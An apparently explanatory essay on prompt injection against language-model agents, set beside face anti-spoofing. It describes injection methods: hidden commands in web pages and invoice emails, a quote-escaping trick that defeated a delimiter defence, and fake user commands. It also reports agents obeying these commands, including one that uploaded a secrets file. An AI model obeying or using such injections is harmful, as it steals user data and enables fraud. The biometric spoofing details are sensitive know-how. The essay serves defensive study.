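# Telling depicted instructions from real ones: what face anti-spoofing can teach defences against prompt injection

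## What a depicted instruction is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which text that has no authority gets the model to act as if the text had authority. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to search the web, open files, send email or run code, often over many steps and with nobody checking each one. Agents have to read a lot of text written by strangers, some of which contains commands. Face recognition has had a similar problem for longer. If a camera opens a door for one person's face, someone will sooner or later show it a printed photo of that face, a mask or a video on a phone. Engineers have developed methods, called anti-spoofing, for telling the person from the likeness.

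Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. One of the messages, from an unknown sender, contains a request to forward the latest invoice to an address outside the firm. An assistant that works properly mentions the request in its summary, perhaps with a warning, whereas one that is fooled forwards the invoice. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes nearly the same case, in which an email assistant obeys a line in a message and sends the whole inbox to a stranger.

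### How the email reaches the model

A language model takes a sequence of text and continues it. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles its input, runs its tool calls and tracks where each piece of text came from. In the inbox example, the harness starts with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and lists its tools, and then adds the owner's request. The model continues this input with a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as opening message 7. The harness recognises the format, fetches message 7 from the mail server, appends its text to the input and runs the model again. The stranger's sentence therefore reaches the model on a later pass, after the owner's request in the same input.

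To keep the pieces of input apart, the harness labels each one with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. A chat template then joins the labelled pieces into one string, putting a marker with the role's name before each piece and usually another marker after it. Models read text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The markers are typically special tokens, which developers reserve for this purpose. A careful harness encodes outside text so that it can never produce a special token. If the stranger's email spells out a marker, the model receives it as ordinary tokens, whose numbers differ from those of the real marker.

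*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) starts from the fact that the system prompt, the request, the retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, divided up by role markers. The paper also traces where roles came from. Early models had none, and might follow a simple sum with another sum, since text often goes on that way. Users got round this by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" themselves, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced the typed words with formal markers that software inserts, and they added more roles as engineering needs came up. Roles began as a way to format text and came to serve a security function that nobody had planned.

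Providers also package the roles differently. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a separate message type for tool output, while Anthropic's Messages interface returns tool output inside a user message, in a block with its own type. In Anthropic's format, the stranger's email would travel within a message whose role is "user", and the block type would identify it as outside text. The paper also finds that a harness can mislabel text, for instance by passing outside content to a second agent as if a user had written it.

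### What the instruction hierarchy asks of a model

Labels help only if a model learns to treat differently labelled text differently. The instruction hierarchy proposed by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue without following it. For example, a car-sales chatbot should agree if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer asks to buy a car for a dollar.

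The training data came in two kinds. For instructions that fit, the researchers took a request such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that do not fit, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. One example asks for the main verbs in a passage that is itself an order to become a greeting bot. The target answer lists the verbs, including the verb of the order, so the model learns to handle the command as data.

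After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data had deliberately excluded them. It also refused some harmless requests. These results are from 2024, on a model that is now very old, and providers now do this kind of training routinely. The published methods have not become much finer-grained, though. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports finding none with more than three or four levels, and proposes one with five.

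Ranking instructions is not enough to handle the inbox example. The owner asked for a summary and never mentioned forwarding, so no higher-ranked instruction forbids it. If the stranger's sentence counts as an instruction of the lowest rank, a model that only settles conflicts will find none and can follow it. Wallace and colleagues address this by grouping unrelated instructions with those that do not fit the higher-ranked ones. For browsing and tool use, they went further and assumed in training that any instruction found there should be ignored. According to He and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives tool outputs no authority by default. The definition below follows the Model Spec in assigning no authority rather than the least authority.

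### Direct and indirect injection

Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text into French, instead obeyed a command inside the text, even when the prompt warned at length that the text might contain such tricks. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which the attacker types a fragment of database code into a form, and a careless program pastes it into its own query and runs it. The cure is to send the query and the data separately, so that the database never parses the data as code. Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, but four days later he published a second post, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). In April 2023 he added that such a separation looked extremely difficult,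 if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the attacker types into the application and targets the developer's instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker never uses the application but places text in content that the agent reads while working, and the victim is usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines, as well as their own test applications. They argued that once an application fetches outside text and feeds it to a model, processing that text comes close to running a stranger's code.

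Greshake and colleagues described several ways for an attacker to deliver the text. The attacker can publish it on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it. Bing's chat sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page that the user had open, and the researchers found that it responded to text on the page which the user could not see. The attacker can also send the text by email, as in the inbox example, and choose who receives it. Another method is to plant a command in a snippet that users copy from a website and paste into the chat themselves. The researchers also built an example with the command hidden in an image.

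### Real and depicted instructions

A command in an agent's input, whether in text or an image, is a *real instruction* if someone used that part of the input to issue the command to this agent and was entitled to direct the agent in the matter. Otherwise, it is a *depicted instruction*. A command can be merely depicted because nobody issued it, because somebody issued it to someone else, or because the person who issued it to the agent had no right to.

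The stranger's email fails on the last count. The word "depicted" fits it a little awkwardly, since the stranger presumably means every word, but meaning an order is not enough to give one to somebody else's assistant. Green makes the general point about speech acts, the things people do by speaking, in *Assertion and Convention*: a form of words can excommunicate someone only if the speaker has the religious authority. The email contains only a likeness of an order backed by the owner's or the developer's authority, and the attack works only if the assistant takes that likeness for a real order.

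Whether someone is entitled to instruct the agent depends on what the instruction is about. The owner can tell the agent to forward invoices but, in most products, cannot cancel the developer's rules. A direct injection, in which the owner tries to override those rules, is therefore also a depicted instruction, even though the owner's other instructions are real.

An instruction's wording, harmfulness and position in the input don't affect whether it is depicted. For example, a polite, harmless line in a newsletter inviting readers to confirm their address is a depicted instruction. An agent need not disregard what depicted instructions tell it. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a website with a link inviting visitors to click for a basketball score. If the user wants the score, the agent should probably click. It is then acting on the user's request and using the website's words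 as information about how to fulfil it. Likewise, an owner who tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant asks for in an email has given a real instruction, whose content comes from the email.

### Two older distinctions

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. An owner who writes "Forward the invoice" to a bookkeeper uses the sentence, and a linguist who remarks that "Forward the invoice" has three words mentions it. Quotation marks are the usual sign of mention, but writers often leave them out. Paul Saka, quoted in *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever 2023), holds that the speaker's intentions settle whether an expression is used or mentioned, while quotation marks are a matter of grammar and optional. Software that relied on quotation marks would therefore miss many mentions. The larger problem is that the distinction between use and mention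 doesn't separate depicted commands from real ones. Nearly all mentioned commands are depicted, but so are many that are used, such as the one in the stranger's email.

The distinction between force and content comes closer to explaining what a depicted instruction is. Content is what a sentence expresses, and force is what the speaker does in uttering it. Green's example is the sentence "You will be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat with the same content. Content can also appear without any force of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry gives the example of someone who asserts that if it is raining there will be umbrella sellers in the street. The speaker utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. The same is true of commands. An owner who writes "if anybody asks you to forward an invoice, tell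 me" has put the words "forward an invoice" into the assistant's input without ordering it to forward one.

A sentence's grammatical form doesn't reliably show whether it is an instruction. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question in form but a request in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* supplement discusses the sentence "When you have finished peeling the potatoes, you'll scrub the latrine", which has the form of a statement about the future but is plainly an order. A filter that searched incoming email for imperatives would therefore miss commands like these and falsely flag every recipe.

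A real instruction needs the content and force of a command, and a speaker with the standing to give it. A sign in the text that could guarantee the force would help a great deal.

### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, argued in "Moods and Performances" (1979) and "Communication and Convention" (1984) that no sign could. He was arguing against Michael Dummett's claim that a general convention links declarative sentences to assertion, so that hearers take anyone who utters one, outside special contexts, to intend to say something true.

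1. A sentence keeps its meaning whether the speaker asserts it, jokes with it or uses it to complete a rhyme. The conventions that give words their meaning therefore leave force open, and if convention fixes force, it must be a further convention.
2. If there were such a convention, a notation could display it. The logician Gottlob Frege proceeded on this principle when he introduced a special sign for assertion.
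3. Some people who are not in earnest want to seem exactly as if they were. Davidson imagines an actor in a scene with a fire, whose part is to warn the others as convincingly as possible. Then a real fire breaks out. The actor shouts the same warnings at the audience, in vain.
4. Frege's sign would not have helped, because the actor would have been using it from the start of the scene.
5. So the presence of the sign does not guarantee the force.

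Davidson rejects the reply that the stage is itself a conventional signal that suspends the usual rules. If it were, he argues, a notation could display that convention too, but no actor or director would ever use the symbol, since it would spoil the performance. Similarly, every liar would adopt a conventional sign of sincerity. Whether a speaker means what they say can always stay hidden, whereas a conventional sign has to be public, and convention cannot tie the two together. Davidson explicitly extends the point from assertions to orders, questions and promises. People do succeed in giving orders, partly by making their intentions plain, but on this view no convention ensures that they succeed.

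An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry credits the argument to both of Davidson's essays, adds deception, jokes and impersonation to the list of cases, and notes that Kent Bach and Robert Harnish made much the same point. Petr Kotatko disagrees. He defends the conventional view by arguing that what matters is the intention a speaker *counts as* having, given convention and social circumstances together, and not the intention in the speaker's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement objects that it is then hard to say when a convention is in force, since people are often unsure whether someone is joking. Whichever side is right, the dispute gives little reason to rely on signs in the text, because even Kotatko's account depends largely on social circumstances, which a sentence in an email cannot include.

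### Marks an attacker can write, and marks only the harness can write

The same argument applies to a family of proposed defences, with the attacker in place of the actor. Examples include putting quotation marks around outside text, adding a line of dashes with a note that data follows, and using a header that names the user as author. If an attacker can type the mark, the attacker will include it or leave it out as the attack requires. This happened within days of the first demonstrations. Willison records that Goodside proposed wrapping the text for translation in quotation marks, in a standard data format, and that at first this looked promising. Brian Mastenbrook then defeated it with text that imitated the format, including what looked like a closing quotation mark and a finished translation, followed by a new command.

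The fourth step of Davidson's argument assumes that anyone who wants to use the sign can do so. That is true of words and punctuation, but it need not be true of a special token that the harness keeps out of all incoming text, or of a note in the harness's own records that message 7 came from the mail server. Some human practices also limit who can perform an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement counts court pronouncements and wedding ceremonies among the acts that really are conventional. An actor who speaks the registrar's lines on stage does not marry anyone, because the actor does not hold the registrar's office.

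The other half of the argument, about hidden intentions, also applies less here. To decide whether to forward the invoice, the assistant mainly needs to know who issued the command. Where a piece of text came from is a public fact that software can record. Marking text with its source won't show whether the owner is joking, but a defence against prompt injection doesn't need to detect that.

Even an unforgeable mark shows only which channel the text came through. If the owner pastes in a snippet from a website and the snippet contains a command, the harness correctly labels it "user", even though the owner did not issue the command. The mark also helps only if the model acts on it. Ye and colleagues point out that the provider controls the role markers while the attacker controls the style of the text, and their experiments suggest that models rely largely on style.

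### Four test cases

An owner asks an assistant to summarise a security report on recent attacks, and the report reproduces a malicious email containing a command. The report's author is quoting the command without giving it. This is true even if the author is the firm's head of security, who may be fully entitled to direct the assistant.

Suppose the owner has written a play and wants the spelling checked. In one scene, a character orders a servant to burn the letters. The line has no quotation marks around it, and the character means it within the story. Outside the story, it has content but no force. Green excludes rehearsing lines and testing a microphone from speech acts for the same reason. The order is still only depicted even if the owner types the scene straight into the chat, so that it arrives with the user's role.

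**A sign in a photograph.** The owner sends the assistant a picture of a loading bay and asks what is in it. A sign on the wall tells drivers to leave parcels at the back gate. The warehouse manager had the authority to put it up, and it is a real instruction to drivers at the bay, but photographing it doesn't make it an instruction to the assistant. The case would be less clear for an agent steering a delivery robot past the actual sign, and would depend largely on whether the robot's operator had told the agent to follow such signs.

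A depicted instruction can be an exact copy of a real one. Last month the owner told the assistant to forward the latest invoice to the firm's accountant. Today an email arrives that contains the same sentence, word for word. The sentence in the email is only a depicted instruction, because the owner has not given the command again. The two sentences differ only in who produced them and when, so no classifier that looks only at the words can tell them apart.

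A photo of a face raises the same difficulty. It can show every feature that the recognition system stored when the person enrolled, so a system that compares only features should accept it, even though the person is not at the camera at that moment. In biometrics, showing such a likeness to the sensor is called a presentation attack, and a test of whether a living person is there is called a liveness check.

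## How face recognition learned to reject photos, masks and replays

### Why a matcher accepts a photo

Face recognition software finds the face in a camera picture and converts it into features, a list of numbers that differs little between two pictures of the same person and a lot between pictures of different people. The software accepts the face if the similarity between these numbers and those stored at enrolment passes a threshold, so it also accepts a good photo of the enrolled person.

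Making a face matcher more accurate doesn't help it reject photos, because developers train matchers to ignore changes in lighting, camera and angle, and the flatness of a print is another such change. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which, with few exceptions, printed photos and replayed videos got through more than 90% of the time. Systems that recognised people more accurately seemed easier to fool. One algorithm accepted fewer of the attacks, but it also rejected many real users. A system that has to resist photos therefore needs a separate check on where the likeness came from.

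### What counts as an attack

The field takes its vocabulary from an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107. The part on testing defines a presentation attack as presenting an artefact or human characteristics to the sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy" (ISO, 2023). The part on terminology defines an artefact as an artificial object or representation that carries a copy of someone's biometric characteristics or a synthetic biometric pattern (ISO, 2023). Photos, masks and videos on a phone are all artefacts. Because it includes human characteristics, the definition of a presentation attack also covers attacks without an artefact, such as using a dead person's finger or surgically altering one's own fingerprints.

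A liveness check ("liveness detection" in the ISO standard) measures a person's anatomy or reactions to determine whether the sample comes from a living subject who is present at the point of capture. The person in a replayed video may be alive but is not present. ISO treats liveness checks as only one part of attack detection, because an attacker can be both alive and present, for example when wearing makeup to look like the account holder.

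The definition depends on intent, but ISO says that attack detection cannot infer the intent of the person at the sensor. A surgical mask worn against infection looks just like one worn to avoid recognition. Detectors therefore look for physical signs of where the sample came from.

Attackers attempt either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, they try to pass as a particular enrolled person, for example to unlock a phone. In evasion, they try not to be recognised as anyone the system knows, perhaps to get past a watchlist or to enrol a second time under another name. The same silicone mask can serve both purposes, but banks worry mostly about impersonation and casinos about evasion.

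### Ink dots, pixels and edges

A photo, mask or replay has gone through an extra stage of reproduction, which usually leaves traces. A printer makes skin tones from dots of ink, and a phone screen from a grid of tiny coloured lights. A camera sensor is also a grid, so when it films a screen the two grids interfere and produce wavy bands called moiré patterns. Paper and glass reflect lamps differently from skin, and a photo has edges where a head has none.

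Early detectors measured these traces with hand-designed statistics. The best known, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its neighbours, notes which are brighter, and counts how often each arrangement occurs across the face. Print grain changes these counts. *Face anti-spoofing based on color texture analysis* (Boulkenafet, Komulainen and Hadid, 2015) applied texture analysis to colour, which printers and screens reproduce imperfectly, instead of to brightness alone.

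They tested their detector on two video collections that researchers still use, CASIA and Replay-Attack. The attackers in CASIA used three methods, each of which gets round a simple check. They bent photos to give them some curvature, cut out the eyes so they could blink from behind the photo, and played videos, which show natural movement.

Texture cues have physical limits. A sharper screen, or a camera too poor to resolve the pixels, weakens the moiré pattern, and a silicone mask has neither ink dots nor pixels. How useful each cue is also depends on the data. *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues* (2022) built a detector that used reflections, moiré patterns and boundaries, trained it on either Replay-Attack or CASIA, and tested it on the other dataset. When the cues were removed one at a time, the detector did worst without the moiré cue on Replay-Attack and without the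 boundary cue on CASIA. A developer who had seen only one of these datasets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which cue to rely on.

### Depth, infrared and pulse

Other checks look for properties of a living head that a flat picture lacks, such as depth. The nose is closer to the camera than the ears, and a time-of-flight sensor measures this difference from how long light takes to return. With an ordinary camera, software has to estimate depth. *Deep Spatial Gradient and Temporal Depth Learning for Face Anti-spoofing* (2020) is one of several papers on training a neural network to do this, in this case from successive video frames. Masks defeat depth checks because they have depth of their own or take on the shape of the wearer's face. Ibsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also give a flat artefact depth by pushing a hand or an object under a T-shirt with a face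 printed on it, which can fool a depth check.

Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible range. Skin and blood absorb light in a characteristic way, which ISO lists among the anatomical signs of liveness. A phone screen emits hardly any infrared, so a video that looks convincing to the eye can appear as a dark rectangle to an infrared camera. Many printing inks also look different in infrared. An infrared check is weaker when the artefact's surface reflects infrared much as skin does, and weaker still against makeup, because most of what the infrared lamp illuminates is real skin.

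Another cue is the pulse. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the face, and because blood absorbs light, the skin changes colour very slightly. Software can average the colour of the cheeks and forehead over several seconds and look for a rhythm. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes this signal as absent from prints and replayed videos. That is true of prints, but a video of a living face records the same colour changes, and whether they survive replay depends on the compression and the screen. A thick mask hides the wearer's skin and therefore the pulse, but makeup doesn't, so the camera picks up the attacker's real pulse. According to Ibsen and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that skilled makeup can get an impostor accepted by a face matcher. A pulse check would give no reason to reject that impostor.

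Extra sensors make an attacker's work harder, since one object then has to look right in visible light, in infrared and in three dimensions. But Manasa and colleagues note that cost and complexity have kept depth and infrared systems out of many products, and that recognition from ordinary colour images remains the most widely deployed kind. Most published research and most of the error rates below also concern ordinary colour images.

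### Detectors that learned the dataset

Detectors soon did very well on the data researchers had collected for them. Several entries in the first two public competitions made no errors. *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?* (de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues, 2013) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. The detectors generalised poorly, and the researchers suspected that the datasets were biased.

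*Deep Spatial Gradient and Temporal Depth Learning for Face Anti-spoofing* reports error rates for early detectors of this kind. Each error rate is the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of real users rejected, so random guessing scores 50%. A motion-based detector scored 50.2% when trained on CASIA and tested on Replay-Attack, and 47.9% the other way round. Two detectors based on local binary patterns scored between 49.7% and 60.6%. A score above 50% is worse than guessing, and suggests that some features typical of fakes in one dataset were typical of real faces in the other.

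Neural networks did not fix this at first. One in the same comparison had error rates of 48.5% and 45.5%. The paper's own method lowered these to 17.0% and 22.8%, but was still wrong about one time in five. A review from the same year, *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020), found that a hand-designed colour-texture method transferred between datasets as well as, or better than, some of the deep networks.

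Training rewards a detector for using any difference between pictures of real faces and pictures of attacks. If a laboratory films all its attacks on one tablet under one lamp, the tablet's colour cast and the lamp's glare will separate the two groups at least as well as any feature of skin. Nothing in the training data marks these differences as accidents of the laboratory. A detector that learns to rely on them will fail in another building with a different lamp.

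New artefacts cause a further problem that new lamps do not. According to ISO, error rates for ordinary recognition should not change much if testers add more people or switch to a different group. Attacks have no comparable population to sample from. Each way of making a false sample counts as a separate attack species with its own error rate, and nobody can list them all. For fingerprints, ISO estimates that known materials already allow tens of thousands of species, if variations in age, thickness, moisture and mixture are counted separately. It concludes that testers cannot assume error rates measured on one set of artefacts will hold for another.

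### Nylon masks

In work from 2025 and 2026, detectors had more mixed results on artefacts they had never seen. Manasa and colleagues bought 28 nylon masks from an Etsy seller who prints a face from a photo onto stretchy cloth. The masks are cheap, anyone can order one, and the fabric takes the shape of the head inside it. Twenty-five volunteers wore the masks on the face and on the back of the head, and the researchers also put masks on mannequins. They filmed with an iPhone and got 51,218 attack images, to compare with 3,760 images of 100 real people.

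The team then ran five existing detectors on the images without further training. Each detector came in four versions, trained on different combinations of three older datasets, none of which contained nylon masks. The results are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of real users rejected. With the mask worn on the face, the best detector had a rate of 1.95% and the worst 17.4%. With the mask on the back of the head, the rates ranged from 4.4% to 28.4%.

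The best detectors coped fairly well with an artefact that was new to them. The researchers suggest that the stretched cloth blurs the printed face and smooths away fine texture, flaws that detectors can pick up. If so, a nylon mask is less new to a detector than to a person. The spread in results across the weakest detector's four versions exceeded its average error, so the choice of training data mattered enormously. Equal error rates also make detectors look better than they would in practice, because the tester sets the threshold using the new attacks, while a bank has to set it before seeing them.

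### Printed T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues studied a stranger case, in which an attacker at an automated border gate opens a jacket to reveal a face printed on a T-shirt and covers their own face with their hands. The dataset has 1,608 pictures of 100 different shirts, worn by eight people in eight poses. Face-detection software found the printed face more than 99% of the time. It usually found the wearer's real face too, but only about 8% of the time when hands covered it. The study builds on one from 2023, in which two recognition systems accepted the shirt in about 99% of attempts when the real face was hidden.

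That earlier study also tested five general-purpose detectors, some of which used depth. A combination of methods gave the best result, an equal error rate of about 12.5%. Most detectors first crop the picture to the face, which in this case removes the clearest evidence of an attack, that the face is on somebody's chest.

The new check uses the whole picture. One program draws a box around the person and another draws a box around each face. If the lowest face starts far below the top of the person, the system reports an attack. This rule separated every shirt from all 152 presentations by real users. It assumes that only one person is in view, which is realistic at a border gate. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might hold the shirt up in front of their own face, and an ordinary detector would then have to take over. Because the designers already knew about the shirt attack,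 the 12.5% is a better guide than the perfect score to what happens with an artefact they did not expect.

### Foundation models

Foundation models are networks trained on large and varied collections of pictures or text and then adapted to particular tasks. Because their training data covers far more than one laboratory's tablet and lamp, one might expect them to learn less about the laboratory and more about faces. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, using four datasets mostly of prints and screen replays.

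They first showed pictures to 16 openly available language models that accept images, and asked each to score from 0 to 1 how likely the face was to be real. The best model had an average error of 31.1%, and several performed at chance level. Performance also depended heavily on the dataset. One model had an error of 9.2% on CASIA and 47.3% on Replay-Attack. The models were small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and had not been trained for the task.

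Training helped a great deal, but mainly on familiar data. The researchers adapted 30 image encoders, which turn pictures into features, by training a small number of added weights. One of the two encoders that transferred best had an average error of 0.4% on new pictures from the dataset it was trained on and 19.8% on the other three datasets. Larger encoders were not reliably better. The same technique worked well on a related problem, spotting passport photos that blend two people's faces, where the best error on unfamiliar datasets was 4.9%. The researchers infer that the signs of a presentation attack are more closely tied to the conditions in which a dataset was filmed than the signs of blending are.

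Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *DINOFAS* that real faces look much the same in every dataset, while attacks vary without limit. Their network therefore learns a single reference point for real faces and scores each picture by its distance from that point, so that anything far away counts as an attack. When they trained it on three datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth, the average error was 9.09%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

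The errors behind this average range from 3.75% on one dataset to 17.25% on Replay-Attack, a 2012 dataset that contains only prints and screens. In another experiment, the researchers trained on all but one of 14 attack types and tested on the missing one, with an average error of 4.31%. Silicone masks, which look alarming to people, gave an error below 1%, whereas printed photos gave 9.88% and the hardest type 19.62%. How convincing an unfamiliar artefact looks is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a detector to catch.

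New cameras will keep creating new conditions. Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, filmed silicone masks with camera glasses indoors, outdoors and through car windows, as a border officer might. The wearer moves, the light changes, and faces blur. One branch of their detector learns to recognise brightness and blur. Another looks for attacks and is penalised during training if its features reveal brightness or blur. They report that the detector achieved a better balance of errors than the methods they compared it with. The dataset has 297,000 images but only four masks, and each test used one mask, so the results are better evidence about new surroundings than about new masks.

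### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Researchers who build a detector usually choose the data on which they report results, but independent tests avoid this. In one such test, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), the US standards agency NIST evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 presentations by real users. The nine kinds of attack were all publicly documented, but NIST kept its images private and did not announce which kinds it would use. All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. The test covered software that works on stored colour images. It left out special sensors, systems that ask the user to do something, and attacks that bypass the camera and feed in false video.

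A detector produces a score, and its operator decides how suspicious a score must be before the system rejects someone. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also rejects more real users. The table shows the share of attacks that got past the best algorithm for each kind of attack, at a setting that rejected 1% of real users.

| Kind of attack | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
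| Photo or screen, with its frame and the holder's hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

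NIST named only the kinds of attack that several developers could detect well. Some of the undisclosed kinds caused high error rates in every algorithm, although none fooled the best algorithm every time. Type 4 was the hardest to detect. To let through no more than 1% of type 4 attacks, an operator would have had to reject about a fifth of real users, even with the algorithm that performed best against that type.

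The figures overstate how well the field as a whole performs, because each comes from the algorithm that did best on that row, and that algorithm differs from row to row. Only a small percentage of the algorithms showed notable ability. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate ones, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack and most kinds of evasion. The algorithms were therefore probably making different mistakes.

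The two rows for photos and screens show that detectors relied on what surrounded the face. Many algorithms did well when the picture showed the edge of the tablet and the fingers holding it, but error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases steeply, when the picture was zoomed in so that only the face remained. A visible frame is good evidence of an attack, as is a face on a chest, and a system should use it. But an attacker can remove the frame by holding the tablet closer to the camera.

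### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security ran a more recent test as part of its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of trials of products that check people's identity online. The phase on presentation attacks began in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*, and the results came out in 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that a test centre in Maryland assessed six active systems, which ask the user to perform an action such as turning their head, and twelve passive ones, which don't. The organisers set limits in advance for attacks accepted, real users rejected and time taken.

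Only one of the twelve passive systems met the limit for accepted attacks, and only two others came close, but eight met the limit for rejected real users. Three of the six active systems met the limit for accepted attacks, but only two met the limit for rejected real users. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of real users, just over the 5% limit.

The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 seconds per check. Idemia Public Security's active system, which met every limit, accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of real users and took 23 seconds. A Paravision executive told Biometric Update that passive checks were no longer the weaker option. Paravision's own results support that claim, but those of the other eleven passive systems do not.

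Most passive products failed in the 2026 rally, although the best algorithms in NIST's 2023 test had caught nearly every photo and silicone mask. The NIST table gives the best result for each kind of attack, which can come from a different algorithm each time, and sets the threshold using the test's own pictures of real users. The rally judged each product as a whole, including the weaknesses a customer would get along with its strengths.

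## The kinds of false instruction, compared with the kinds of false face

An attacker with a deepfake video of an account holder can play it on a tablet in front of the camera, or feed it into the software through a program that imitates a webcam. The fake is the same in both cases, but the defences that might stop it are different. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of a standard for attacks behind the camera, therefore defines an attack type as a combination of entry method and species of fake. False instructions can also be classified by how the attacker made the item and where it enters the agent.

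ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) groups fakes into species by how they were made. By that reasoning, a thousand emails that order a payment in slightly different words are one species, and counting them as a thousand attacks can mislead. Zorz reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. He warns that when a red team, the people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, finds more attacks, they may be one attack repeated many times.

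### Bare commands

The simplest false instruction is a command placed in content, with no attempt to pass it off as anyone else's. Criminals already do this on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), a study presented that September, covers how common such text is on the web, which techniques its writers use and what they want.

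Attackers also send false instructions by email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. To a human reader, the messages were ordinary invoice fraud. They went mostly to financial controllers, appeared to come from the firm's own chief executive or co-founder, and pressed for payment of about $88,000 to a cybersecurity company before a 10% discount ran out. The same emails also contained a command for any agent that might read them, formatted to be invisible and written in unusual characters instead of ordinary letters.

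The user does not have to open the message. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs presented a group of attacks on browser agents called PleaseFix. According to *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026), the user only has to ask the assistant to sort the mail. A command hidden in one message can then lead the agent to read private files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts.

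Some people plant commands for reasons other than theft. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) mentions researchers who hid text in their own academic papers to get favourable verdicts from AI peer reviewers.

The face attack most like a bare command is the printed photo, which is also cheap and needs no skill, but the resemblance is limited. A photo gets past a matcher because it shows the features of an enrolled person, whereas a bare command imitates no one. The command succeeds only if the model tends to follow whatever instructions it reads, and a face recognition system with the same fault would open the door for any face. A hidden command is also harder for people to notice, because the mail program does not display it to the inbox's owner, while a guard beside the camera would see a printed photo.

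### Imitating a user, a message or the model's reasoning

An attacker can also write the command to sound like the user. This is closer to a mask, because it imitates someone the system accepts. It is easier to make than a silicone mask, which has to resemble one enrolled person. The command only has to sound like users in general, because although the inbox's owner may have a recognisable way of writing, a model doesn't normally compare a request with the owner's earlier ones.

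Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of secrets. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to send the file away. Most of the models uploaded the file to a remote server in 0–2% of attempts. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, at 26%.

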